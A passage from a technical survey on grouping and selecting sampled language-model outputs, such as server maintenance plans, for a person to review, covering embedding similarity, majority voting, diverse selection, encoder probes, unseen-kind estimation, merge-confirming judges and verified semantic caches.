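No published study appears to have tested whether embedding distance predicts differences in labelled risk or side effects among plans sampled for the same request. The closest evidence comes from labelled answers and from records of completed agent runs.

Kadadekar tested a safety score that averages the embeddings of known safe answers and measures how similar a new answer is to that average. The main tests used four encoders and two collections of answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe, with controls for differences between prompts. The AUROC was between 0.457 and 0.545, close to chance. One collection had 1,743 test pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. With the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the safe answer got the higher score in 48.3% of these pairs. Ranking the answers in that collection by length alone worked better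 than the score with any encoder.

The embeddings did contain some information about safety. When Kadadekar also used labelled unsafe answers, and scored each answer along the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one, the AUROC rose to between 0.588 and 0.738. This was still too weak for a filter, because thresholds meant to let through 5% of unsafe answers accepted only 7% to 26% of safe ones. These tests don't show how often two close answers have different labels, because they compare each answer with an average rather than with other answers, as grouping does.

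Embeddings are better at detecting large differences in content. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, found that the embeddings of unsafe responses to a prompt were mostly separate from those of refusals.

The most favourable result for embeddings comes from Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*. They had three models attempt each task 50 times, embedded every action and environment response, and averaged the embeddings for each run. Comparing a run with the average successful run and the average failed run predicted whether it had succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.90, so averaging over many steps did not erase the information about outcomes.

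This method needed about 33 labelled runs per task and used the environment's responses, which don't exist yet for a plan awaiting approval. A successful run can also be unsafe. In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's test without a reviewer, the agent completed every task, but more than a third of the completions were unsafe.

Data may already exist to test directly whether similar plans differ in safety. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a set of complete robot plans from six planners. Three judges labelled each plan safe or unsafe by majority vote, taking the surroundings into account. *CAPSafe* (2026) scores each plan separately for success and safety. A researcher could take pairs of successful plans for the same task and count how often pairs above a similarity threshold have different safety labels. The researcher would need to compare the result with random pairs for the same task, because if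 most plans are safe, most pairs will have matching labels however similar the plans are.

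## Choosing representatives, and whether grouping improves the set shown

After a program divides a pool of outputs into groups, it has to choose one output from each group to show. The resulting list may be no better than the same number of outputs drawn at random from the pool. A random draw needs no encoder, threshold or judge, so it is the natural baseline for any grouping method.

### Five rules applied to one group

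Suppose a program has put these five server plans into one group. The second text appears twice. The numbers are invented. The score comes from a reward model, which developers train to predict how highly people would rate a text.

| Plan | Copies | Probability of this exact text | Average similarity to the other outputs | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old logs. | 1 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 5 |
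| Delete all logs older than 30 days. | 2 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 6 |
| Back up the old logs, then delete them. | 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 7 |
| Copy the old logs to the backup drive, check the copy, then delete the originals. | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.82 | 8 |

Five common rules give different results:

- The most probable text is "Delete the old logs." This rule favours short, conventional texts.
- The most frequent wording is "Delete all logs older than 30 days." In a small pool this is partly luck, and among plans of several paragraphs no wording is likely to appear twice.
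- The most central output is "Back up the old logs, then delete them." This rule favours whatever the members of the group have in common.
- The highest-scored output is the longest plan. This rule favours what people rewarded in the training data, which may be care or just length.
- A random draw favours each kind of plan in proportion to its numbers, so it shows a plan without a backup 60% of the time.

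The rule matters this much only because the group contains a merge error. If the program had kept the plans with a backup in a separate group, every rule would have shown one of them.

The preference for short texts arises because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the text grows. This preference can be useful. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports that in pools of database queries sampled at a high temperature, 71% of the shortest fifth ran without an error, compared with 0.5% of the longest fifth. However, a plan may be longer because it includes a safety step.

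Averaging the log-probability over tokens can create the opposite bias, towards longer texts, because later tokens are easier to predict. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, found that the average rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth. They also tested how well a cutoff on log-probability separates correct from incorrect answers. Accuracy improved as the cutoff rose to about −2.5, levelled off, and fell once the cutoff passed −1. They concluded that a program should discard very unlikely texts but not try to maximise probability. The drop in accuracy above −1 is weak support for this, since any sufficiently strict cutoff will reject correct answers.

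A program can apply the centrality rule to a whole pool by choosing the outputs with the highest average similarity to all the others. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* reports that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, ten outputs chosen this way were correct 77% of the time, compared with 68% for ten random ones. They also contained fewer distinct final answers, averaging 1.26 instead of 1.54. Applying the rule to the whole pool therefore suits questions with one answer, but to produce a varied set, a program has to group the outputs first and apply the rule within each group.

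A general language model can also do the scoring. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that groups outputs by their embeddings, then asks a model to pick the best member of the largest group based on correctness, completeness and reasoning. The result depends on the judge. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Zhang (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-3B write 16 research ideas on each of ten topics, and compared a reranked selection with the first ideas in the pool. The same model scored the ideas on a rubric, and the reranked ideas averaged 2.7, compared with 3.9 for the first ideas. A stronger model would probably rank the ideas better.

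Some programs choose representatives without forming groups. In a method that Ibrahim and colleagues adapted from Ruan and colleagues, the program starts with the most central output and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those it has already chosen. When it stops, it has also computed the greatest distance from any omitted output to the nearest chosen one, which is the r in Lr, the worst-case bound on lost value. The method's weakness is that it tends to choose garbled outputs early, because they are far from everything else.

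### When a large group is likely to be right

A group's share of the pool estimates the probability that the model gives that kind of answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of samples grows, a majority vote converges to the model's most probable answer. More samples therefore make the vote more reliably right if the correct answer is more probable than every wrong one, and more reliably wrong otherwise. Group size is thus good evidence of correctness when correct answers agree and mistakes differ from one another, as AlphaCode's developers argued for programs.

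Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models to 150 competition mathematics questions. The majority answer was correct 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses 87.7% of the time. When the majority was wrong, the correct answer was present in only 43% of cases, so choosing a different response could not have corrected the rest. The five most frequent answers included the correct one almost as often as all 16 responses did.

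Eight more responses from the same model rarely changed the result. Running eight programs written by the model helped more. Ma and Zhang replaced the majority answer only when at least six programs agreed on a different one, which corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

Agreement among samples is weaker evidence of correctness when a model repeats the same mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, with 50 samples per question. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of the samples agreed. GPT-4.1 is now an old model. A more accurate model would make fewer such errors, but its samples could still mostly agree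 on the questions it gets wrong.

Models share mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of shared mistakes. Let p be the chance that any one vote is correct, and ρ the correlation between the correctness of two votes. The share of correct votes among N then has variance

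p(1 − p)/N · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With independent votes, ρ is 0 and the variance falls towards zero as N grows. Otherwise it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. N correlated votes give the same variance as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, 20 votes are equivalent to about 4.2 independent ones, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than 5. *The Six Sigma Agent* justifies its vote with a binomial calculation, which assumes that ρ is 0.

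A second problem is that when several answers are correct, they split the votes. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves that with up to ℓ correct answers, the most common answer can be wrong only if at least 1/(ℓ + 1) of the votes are wrong. This threshold is a half with one correct answer and a fifth with four. For example, if four correct answers each get 19% of the votes, a wrong answer with the remaining 24% wins.

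### Why popularity says little about a plan

Most requests for plans have many acceptable answers, so neither of the conditions that make a vote informative is likely to hold. Good plans differ from one another, and bad ones may be alike, since a model can easily leave out a backup again and again. A plan's popularity is some evidence that it is conventional and perhaps feasible, but doesn't show that it suits this administrator. The plan may be common in a model's outputs because it is common in the training data, and it may be common there because it works.

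Someone who will carry out only one plan also cares more about the best option than the typical one. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) makes this point about new products, where success depends on the best idea. The expected quality of the best idea rises with the number of ideas, their average quality, and how much their quality varies. If a model writes an exceptional kind of plan 5% of the time, a pool of 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one, but it will usually contain only one or two, which a program that showed only the largest groups would drop.

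### Reducing 100 answers to a few

A set of outputs has good coverage if at least one of them is correct. Coverage is a useful measure for a reading list when the reader can recognise a correct answer on sight. Shi and colleagues tested whether grouping improves it. They had Qwen-2.5-3B generate 100 answers to each problem from GSM8K and from BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and then kept k answers in one of three ways:

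- the k most probable answers;
- the most probable answer from each of k groups formed by shared character sequences;
- the most probable answer from each of k groups formed by k-means on embeddings.

Grouping answers by their embeddings gave the best coverage for every number of answers tested. With 25 answers, coverage reached 95%, compared with 92% for the most probable answers. With three answers, the advantage was 3 to 4 percentage points. Encoder size made almost no difference. With 10 answers, coverage was 91.7% using an encoder with 0.5 billion parameters and 91.8% using one with 1.5 billion.

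One of their problems, about arranging a marching band in rows, shows how much the choice of representative can matter. Only 22 of the 100 answers were correct, but 9 of the 10 groups contained at least one correct answer. The most probable member was correct in 5 groups, whereas random picks would have been correct in about two if the groups were of equal size. Choosing by probability therefore helped here, but a perfect judge would have found a correct answer in all 9.

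Shi and colleagues didn't compare these sets with random ones, so their experiment doesn't show whether grouping is better than choosing answers at random. It does support grouping over ranking by probability, but that baseline is easy to beat because the most probable answers in a pool are often close copies of each other.

### Comparisons with random samples

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* includes that comparison. Its own selection rule, PoolDPP, favours sets of outputs that are individually probable and whose embeddings point in different directions. The team compared it with k-means grouping, which showed the most probable output from each group, and with ordinary random samples. For each of 50 GSM8K problems, they used 100 pools of 100 outputs from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and chose ten outputs from each pool.

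| How the ten outputs were chosen | Sets with a correct answer | Accuracy per answer | Distinct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.925 | 0.682 | 1.54 |
| K-means, most probable member | 0.905 | 0.560 | 1.52 |
| PoolDPP, most diverse setting | 0.915 | 0.502 | 1.75 |
| Most central in the pool | 0.913 | 0.773 | 1.26 |

Sets chosen by grouping were more diverse than random samples but no more likely to contain a correct answer, and far more of their answers were wrong. Random samples already contained a correct answer almost as often as possible, since only 98.7% of the pools contained one.

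To see what the extra diversity consisted of, the team labelled pairs of outputs from the same set, using a version of the encoder that reads an instruction along with the text. The share of pairs with different final answers rose from 12% for random samples to 31% for PoolDPP, while the share with the same answer but a different derivation barely changed, from 9% to 11%. On problems with a single correct answer, a set with more different answers will usually have more wrong ones. The derivation figures are less reliable, because the model's labels conflicted with a rule based on the arithmetic in 87 of 100 cases where the rule found a difference. Temperature may also have affected the comparison, since the random samples were drawn at a lower one.

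Some of the selected outputs were unusual only in form. For a problem about walking dogs, PoolDPP picked one solution in Russian and a blank template. The diversity was useful for another problem, which said that a blogger wrote "2/5 times more articles" on Tuesday than on Monday. This can mean 7 articles or 2. Most random samples used 7, but PoolDPP's set included both readings.

Selection helped on harder problems. On 100 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, PoolDPP's sets of ten contained a correct answer 77.7% of the time, compared with 73.5% for random sets. The gain came almost entirely from the three hardest of five levels. K-means reached 76.3% on pools sampled at a lower temperature, and the data can't show whether it was really worse than PoolDPP. These pools held about 21 distinct answers each and contained a correct one 88.9% of the time, which left more room for a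 selection method to improve on random selection.

The third test is closer to what a person choosing among plans needs. It uses Ambrosia, a set of ambiguous questions about databases, each with two or three valid readings. For example, "Which terminals are in airports?" can mean terminals in every airport or in at least one. For each of 100 questions, the team sampled pools of 200 queries, chose three from each pool, and ran those three to see which readings they covered.

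| How the three queries were chosen | Valid readings covered | Queries matching a valid reading |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 23.3% | 39.4% |
| K-means, most probable member | 24.0% | 36.4% |
| PoolDPP, widest coverage | 25.1% | 32.2% |

All the methods covered about half of the readings in their pools, but the pools held at most 42% of the valid readings, so even a perfect selection method would have missed most of them. At the best temperature, increasing the pool from 25 outputs to 200 raised the share of valid readings it held only from 33% to 42%.

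The evidence on open-ended text comes only from automatic measures. The team had Gemma continue 50 passages from the web and chose ten of 400 continuations. PoolDPP's sets were more spread out than those from k-means at about the same average probability, even when measured with an encoder that neither method had used. When the team asked Qwen3-8B to pick ten varied, high-quality continuations from 40, its choices were less probable and less varied by embedding than those of k-means. Nobody read the sets to see whether the extra spread was useful.

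For research ideas, Zhang compared random choice with a rule that selects ideas one at a time. Each step picks the idea with the highest value of

λq − (1 − λ)s

where q reflects the idea's rank, s is its similarity to the closest idea already selected, and λ was 0.65. The program picked four of the 16 ideas on each topic, and the model then rewrote them in detail. Over ten topics, this gave 23.7 ideas that were both strong and distinct, compared with 22.2 when the four were random. Without rewriting, no method produced a single strong idea. The diversity rule thus added about 7% over chance, by the scores of the same small model that wrote the ideas, while the rewriting made nearly all the difference.

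### Checking an encoder with paired edits

One explanation for the weak results on GSM8K is that the encoder measured the wrong differences. PoolDPP tested this with a paired-edit probe, which made two altered copies of a sampled output. One copy had a critical edit, which changed something that matters, such as the final answer or an arithmetic operator. The other had a surface edit, which changed only the form, such as by replacing "So" with "Therefore" and renaming list markers. For database queries, PoolDPP also ran the edited versions to confirm that the critical edit changed the result and the surface edit didn't.

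The probe's score is the AUROC, which here is the chance that a critical edit moves an embedding further than a surface edit does. Each column of the table uses about 470 to 580 outputs.

| Encoder | Final answer changed | Operator changed | Query condition changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.051 | 0.353 | 0.740 |
| The same, with an instruction | 0.151 | 0.842 | 0.892 |

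With the encoder used for GSM8K, changing the final answer almost always moved the embedding less than changing the layout, so a program that picks outputs whose embeddings are far apart will mostly pick ones that differ in layout. The perfect score in the last column is misleading because the surface edits to queries changed only capital letters and spacing, which MiniLM-L6 ignores.

In the last row, the encoder was instructed to represent a solution by its final answer and sequence of operations, and to ignore wording. This improved the probe's scores and raised the number of distinct answers in PoolDPP's sets from 1.75 to 1.94, but the share of sets with a correct answer stayed at 0.91. That share rose only when the team extracted each final answer and attached it to the embedding with nearly all the weight. It then reached 0.975, close to the limit of 0.987. Diverse selection can therefore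 work well when the distance measures the right feature, though few plans have a feature as easy to extract as a final answer.

A designer could build the same probe for server plans in an afternoon. The critical edit would remove the backup, and the surface edit would reword a heading. A score near or below 0.5 would show that the encoder can't reliably separate those plans.

### Widening the pool before grouping it

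If the pool lacks an option, changing how the software generates outputs may help more than changing how it selects them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested an instruction to stand out from other responses, and also a method that starts with one planning request. The model proposes five broad directions for the task, and the software then asks for 30 outputs in each direction. The researchers compared this method with others that generate a pool, show the model some of its outputs, and ask for something different.

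They measured variety in five ways because relying on a single measure can be misleading. The last column gives each measure's value for a pool of four outputs made up of two pairs of identical outputs, with a cosine distance of 0.8 between the pairs.

| Measure | What it averages | Two identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise distance | the distance between every two outputs | 0.53 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | the distance from each output to its closest neighbour | 0 |
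| Distance to the centre | the distance from each output to the most central one | 0.40 |
| Spanning-tree distance | the links in the shortest network that joins all outputs | 0.27 |
| Region entropy | how evenly outputs fill k-means regions, from 0 to 1 | 1 (with two regions) |

Half of this pool is redundant, yet only the nearest-neighbour distance is zero.

Compared with plain requests, combining the five directions with the instruction to stand out raised the average pairwise distance by 0.17 for GPT-5.4, 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best methods that showed the model earlier outputs raised it by 0.17, 0.21 and 0.13, respectively. For GPT-5.4, those methods used 3.7 times as many tokens as plain requests, while the directions used 1.6 times as many.

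Directions could greatly help someone who reads only a few outputs. On average, 7.4 outputs drawn at random from the pools with directions had as much region entropy as all 150 outputs from plain requests. It took 17.9 outputs with only the instruction to stand out added to the request. However, methods that showed the model earlier outputs did best on nearest-neighbour distance, which suggests that outputs within one direction still tend to resemble each other and that removing duplicates is still worthwhile. All five measures depend on embeddings, and no people judged the ideas, so the measures may reflect differences that a reader would ignore.

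Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, separate the choice of idea from the choice of words. The model first writes a short intent, such as a few keywords, at a high temperature, and then writes the full response at a lower one. Changing one keyword can change the whole plan, whereas most random changes in a long text affect only the phrasing. They motivate the method with an identity for the entropy of the response r given an intent i:

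H(r) = H(i) + H(r | i) − H(i | r)

Raising the temperature for the intent increases the first term. Raising it for the response increases the second but can also increase the third, as the response drifts from its intent. On mathematics and programming problems, the method raised the chance that at least one of several outputs was correct.

Asking for a list may be even simpler. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for as many answers as possible in one request gave more varied sets than repeatedly asking for one or two. It also reports that no model had the widest coverage on every question.

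### Estimating the kinds of output that never appeared

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that they haven't seen. Suppose that n outputs contain k kinds, of which f₁ appear exactly once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next output is of a new kind as f₁/n. McCabe and colleagues convert this into an estimate of the total number of kinds:

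kn / (n − f₁)

Dividing k, the number of kinds seen, by 1 − f₁/n estimates the total number of kinds, where n is the number of outputs and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear once. The divisor is the estimated probability that the next output is of a kind already seen. If ten outputs fall into four kinds, two of which appear once, the estimate is 4/(1 − 2/10) = 5, so the pool has probably missed one kind. The estimate is accurate if all kinds are about equally common, and too low if many are rare.

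If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate equals k. For the administrator's pool of nine, six, three and two plans, the estimate is four kinds, even though the model's next plan might be of a new kind, such as attaching a second disk. If every output is of a different kind, the formula divides by zero.

McCabe and colleagues address both cases by computing a fractional number of groups from an entailment classifier's probabilities. Their estimator uses the larger of the two numbers, or the fractional one alone when every output is different. They used it to correct semantic entropy, which small samples tend to underestimate. With ten samples, the corrected version had a smaller error than two existing estimators for all five models on all four datasets. They couldn't check the estimated number of kinds directly, because nobody knows how many kinds of answer a model could give.

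Grouping errors distort the estimate because the formula depends heavily on the number of single-member groups. Suppose the ten outputs really form groups of five, three, one and one, which gives an estimate of 5. If a split error separates one output from the group of five, there are now five groups, three with a single member, and the estimate rises to 7.1. If a merge error instead joins the two single outputs, the estimate falls to 3. Splitting plans over trivial wording therefore adds many unseen options to the estimate that don't exist, while merging too freely makes the pool appear complete.

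Even with perfect groups, the estimate covers only what the model would write for the same request at the same temperature. If the model never produces the second reading of an ambiguous question, drawing more samples will not reveal it.

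## Ways to keep decision-relevant differences visible

Drawing more samples doesn't help a reader if the program then hides the new options by merging them. A designer can try to prevent this by changing the encoder, having a model confirm each merge, comparing plans on listed attributes, or showing how the outputs in a group differ.

### Changing the encoder

The cheapest change leaves the encoder alone and reweights the numbers it produces, as in Cao's method for negation. Let vₖ be the average amount by which position k in the embedding makes a paraphrase more similar to a sentence than a negated copy is, scaled so that the largest value is 1. The method multiplies position k of every embedding by

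wₖ = exp(a·vₖ) / Σ exp(a·vⱼ)

With a = 0, all positions have equal weight and cosine similarity is unchanged. With a = 4, the most helpful position gets about 55 times (e⁴) the weight of a position that makes no difference. On the three-option test that mixes negation with antonyms, using 200 examples raised the average accuracy of three encoders built on large language models from 65% to 77%. A program can apply the weights only to the comparisons that need them, because the original embeddings don't change.

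Retraining an encoder can make it worse at other tasks. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* reports a test at the database company Redis in which researchers trained two versions of each of four encoders to match questions with passages that answer them. The second version was also trained to distinguish sentences from near-misses, which were copies with a negation added, roles or modifiers swapped, or a spatial relation reversed.

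They then measured how well each version found relevant texts in other collections, using nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant texts are nearer the top of the first ten results. The extra training lowered the score by 8% to 9% for three small encoders and by 40% for a larger one, from 0.54 to 0.32. Each encoder had a fixed training time, so the version with the extra training was probably trained on fewer ordinary examples, which may explain part of the drop.

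In return, negated and spatially reversed sentences moved clearly away from their originals, but sentences with swapped roles or modifiers still didn't form a separate cluster. The researchers argue that an embedding that has to stay close to everything a text mentions becomes roughly a sum of its parts, which doesn't depend on their order. Such an embedding can't easily record whether the plan copies the old logs and deletes the new ones or the reverse.

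The loss in retrieval matters most when one encoder serves several purposes. A designer could keep a separate encoder for grouping, where finding the right topic matters less because all the texts answer the same request. The Redis test did not measure how well the retrained encoders group paraphrases, though, so they might make more split errors.

The trade-off may also depend on the task. *Towards Effective Negation Modeling in Joint Audio-Text Models for Music* (2026) describes models that match recordings with captions. The training included an added term that pushes each caption away from its negated copy. Retrieval with ordinary captions stayed about the same, and negated captions almost never retrieved the original recording any more. These models had to learn one kind of edit in a narrow domain, while the Redis encoders had to learn several kinds across general text.

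*E-SENS* (2026) avoids retraining. It splits a search query into what the user wants and what the user excludes, then lowers the score of documents that match the excluded part. This would suit a request such as "free some space without deleting logs". It helps less with comparing two sampled plans, because the difference the reader wants to exclude isn't specified in either plan.

Other encoders take both a text and an instruction, such as "compare by risk". *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) adapts a general encoder's embeddings to such an instruction. It tests whether texts are grouped correctly by a stated aspect, whether sentence-pair similarity follows that aspect, and whether a text lies closer to a matching text than to a non-matching one. *CIM-Embed* (2026) extends the idea to images and text.

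Encoders differ in how well they follow instructions. Of the four instruction-taking encoders that Cao tested, only two handled complex negation better than other encoders of similar size. Instructions about risk are also harder to follow than instructions about topic, because the encoder would have to infer what would happen if someone carried out the plan. In the paired-edit probe, an instruction helped an encoder detect changed arithmetic, but that change was written in the text.

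### Having a judge confirm each merge

The Redis researchers recommend using cosine similarity only to find candidates and leaving the decision to a second model, which can be small. They tested several ways of scoring a table of similarities between every token in one text and every token in the other. MaxSim, a common rule that combines each token's highest similarity, ranked search results well. But it gave near-misses almost the same scores as identical texts, because most tokens still have a good match after two words swap places. A small neural network that read the whole table gave near-misses much lower scores.

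An equivalence judge can do the same job without training, and a designer can tell it what matters. In the example of the five server plans, with their invented similarities, the embedding pass proposes every pair at 0.70 or above, which is five of the ten pairs. For each proposed pair, the judge then decides whether the two plans give the same answers to two questions: "Is there more space today?" and "Can we read an old log next month?"

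| Proposed pair | Similarity | More space today? | Old log readable? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (back up, delete) and B (delete) | 0.88 | yes, yes | yes, no | keep apart |
| A and C (move the logs) | 0.84 | yes, yes | yes, yes | merge |
| D (enlarge the disk) and E (attach a disk) | 0.82 | no, no | yes, yes | merge |
| B and C | 0.74 | yes, yes | no, yes | keep apart |
| C and E | 0.71 | yes, no | yes, yes | keep apart |

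If the judge makes no mistakes, the groups are {A, C}, {B} and {D, E}, which preserve the differences that matter to a person in a hurry and to a person who may need a log. To prevent chaining, the program should add an output to a group only after the judge has matched it with every member.

If the embedding pass proposed 1% of the roughly 8 million pairs in a pool of 4,000 outputs, the judge would check about 80,000. But it would never check duplicates whose embeddings are far apart, so those split errors would remain. Lowering the proposal threshold would reduce these errors but require more judge calls.

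A judge that gives a probability also needs a cutoff. Suppose that a merge error costs m, a split error costs s, and the judge puts the chance that two outputs are the same at p. Merging has an expected cost of (1 − p)m and keeping both has an expected cost of ps, so the program should merge only if

p > m / (m + s)

If hiding a distinct plan is 20 times as bad as showing a duplicate, merging two plans is worthwhile only when the judge's probability that they are the same exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. This assumes the judge's probabilities are accurate.

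### What verification achieved in semantic caches

The most thorough measurements of two-stage checking come from semantic caches. A semantic cache stores a language model's past answers. When a new question is similar enough to an old one, the cache returns the old answer instead of having the model generate a new one. "How do I pause my subscription?" and "How do I cancel my subscription?" have similar embeddings but need different answers.

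In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed 60,000 chatbot requests and 150,000 web searches through such a cache. The table comes from the November 2026 version of their study. Both percentages are shares of all requests.

| Similarity threshold | Chatbot: answers reused | Chatbot: wrong answers | Searches: answers reused | Searches: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
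| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

At a similarity threshold of 0.80, two in five of the answers reused for searches counted as wrong. The chatbot requests were encoded with an E5 model, whose similarity scores mostly lie above 0.7, so nearly everything passed the 0.80 threshold.

The true error rates are probably lower than these. The benchmarks count a reused answer as wrong if the two questions have different labels, and some labels separate questions that differ only in word order. One annotator checked samples without seeing the labels. At similarities of 0.97 or more, an estimated 81% to 88% of the "wrong" answers were fine to reuse, which would lower the chatbot error rate at that threshold from 5.2% to about 1%. Between 0.80 and 0.97, the annotator would have reused 3 of 25 "wrong" chatbot answers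 and 10 of 25 "wrong" search answers. Correcting the labels at 0.97 and above barely changed how the methods compared at the same error rate.

Xin and Abouelseoud added a verifier to these thresholds, a small model that reads the new question together with the stored answer. The cache reuses answers above 0.97 without a check, sends those in a band below it to the verifier, and generates a new answer for the rest. They tested the verifier as released and after fine-tuning it on labelled examples from each dataset. The next table shows the largest gain in the share of answers reused, in percentage points, over a plain threshold with the same error rate. The third dataset consists of questions from Quora.

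| Verifier | Chatbot | Searches | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (uses the benchmark's labels) | +20.6 | +27.9 | +11.3 |
| As released | +3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned | +6.9 | +2.3 | +0.9 |

For the two real verifiers, Xin and Abouelseoud set the cutoff on earlier requests and measured the gain on later ones. On searches, the released verifier did worse than a plain threshold at five of six settings. Two larger released models ranked answers about as well as the small one, so the verifier's small size did not explain its poor results. The fine-tuned verifier beat the plain threshold at all 18 settings across the three datasets.

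Verification reduced errors mostly by reusing fewer answers. At one good setting for searches, chosen after seeing the results, the fine-tuned verifier cut wrong answers from 34.3% to 10.8% of requests, while reuse fell from 85.6% to 50.3%. A stricter threshold with no verifier could have reached the same error rate with about 45.8% reuse, so the verifier itself added about 4.5 points of reuse.

At the widest band, the checks added only 9 to 19 milliseconds to the average request. Each check took about 33 milliseconds, and 27% of chatbot requests and 58% of searches needed one. Checking with a large language model would take longer, but the study did not measure that. Xin sells a verification service based on these methods, although the study reports the failures as plainly as the gains.

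Fine-tuning the verifier requires enough labels, and those labels have to stay relevant. On searches, fine-tuning made the verifier worse with 500 examples or fewer and began to help at 1,000. On customer-support messages to Comcast, fine-tuning lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.68. In that dataset, only 1.0% of candidate answers were reusable in the training period, compared with 5.2% later.

*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a new question matches a stored one. The judge runs after the user has received a reply, so nobody waits for the check. If it approves the match, later users get the stored answer. The judge has to confirm that the two questions have the same intent, that names, places, times and quantities match, and that the answer doesn't need to be recent or personal. Claude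 Opus 4.5 agreed with human verdicts on 99 of 100 borderline pairs. In simulations that assumed a perfect judge, the method served up to 3.9 times as many requests from a store of vetted answers.

Xin and Abouelseoud found much lower agreement between a language model and their annotator on borderline pairs, 53% when the verdicts included one for partly reusable answers and 71% when there were only two verdicts. This doesn't contradict the 99% result, because the models, instructions and samples differed. But a designer can't assume 99% agreement without checking the particular judge on the particular texts.

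### From cached questions to sampled plans

A cache has a simpler test of sameness than a program that groups plans. Two questions are the same for a cache if one answer serves both, and for many questions a person can check that. Two plans may both answer the request well and still differ in a way that matters. A cache's user may also notice a wrong answer, but the administrator never sees a plan that a merge error has hidden.

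The embedding stage is less useful for plans than for caches, because many wrong matches in a cache come from different topics, while all the plans in a pool share one. Skipping the judge at high similarities is also unsafe for plans. Reusing cached answers above 0.97 similarity without a check worked well, but in Frias's audit a harmful edit scored 0.9997. Plans are safe to merge without a check only if their texts match character for character and the same person or program would carry them out.

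A person waiting for 20 plans can tolerate a delay of several seconds, so the program can use a strong judge and detailed questions. Fine-tuning is less practical here than for a cache, which receives similar traffic every day, because an administrator may never ask for plans to free disk space again.

The cache results also suggest comparing an output with more than its nearest neighbour. On searches, when the nearest stored question was a wrong match in the band below 0.97, one of the next four was a correct and sufficiently similar match 19% of the time. Letting the released verifier consider a second candidate raised reuse by 1.2 points on average, but also significantly raised the error rate at 19 of 36 settings, because a weak judge makes more mistakes when it has more chances to approve a merge.

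### Merging only plans with the same attributes

A program can have a model fill in a short form for each plan and merge only the plans whose forms match, instead of judging whole texts. For the server, the form might cover whether the old logs remain recoverable, which permissions the plan uses, which data it changes, and what it costs.

| Plan | Old logs recoverable | Permissions used | Data changed | Cost |
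|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: back up the logs, then delete them | yes | log folder, second drive | old logs | storage |
| B: delete the logs | no | log folder | old logs | none |
| C: move the logs to other storage | yes | log folder, second drive | old logs | storage |
| D: enlarge the disk | yes | disk settings | none | hardware |
| E: attach a second disk | yes | disk settings | none | hardware |

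The forms give the groups {A, C}, {B} and {D, E}, the same as the judge with two questions. The administrator can also see why the program separated A from B.

The grouping depends on how finely the form records each value. If it named the particular drives, A and C would go into separate groups. If it recorded cost as above or below $75, an $80 disk and a $70 disk would also be separated, although the difference is trivial.

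Extraction errors add up across attributes. Suppose each of k yes-or-no attributes is extracted correctly with probability q, independently each time. Two identical plans agree on one attribute if the extractions are both right or both wrong, so they agree on all k with probability

(q² + (1 − q)²)ᵏ

Suppose a model fills in a form with four two-valued attributes for each plan, and a program merges plans whose forms match. If the model gets each attribute right 90% of the time, with independent errors, the program would separate identical plans about 55% of the time and merge plans that differ in one attribute 10% of the time. At 99% accuracy, these error rates fall to 8% and 2%. Adding attributes preserves more differences but leaves more duplicates. Having the model compare two plans attribute by attribute, instead of filling in each form separately, might avoid some splits caused by inconsistent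 wording.

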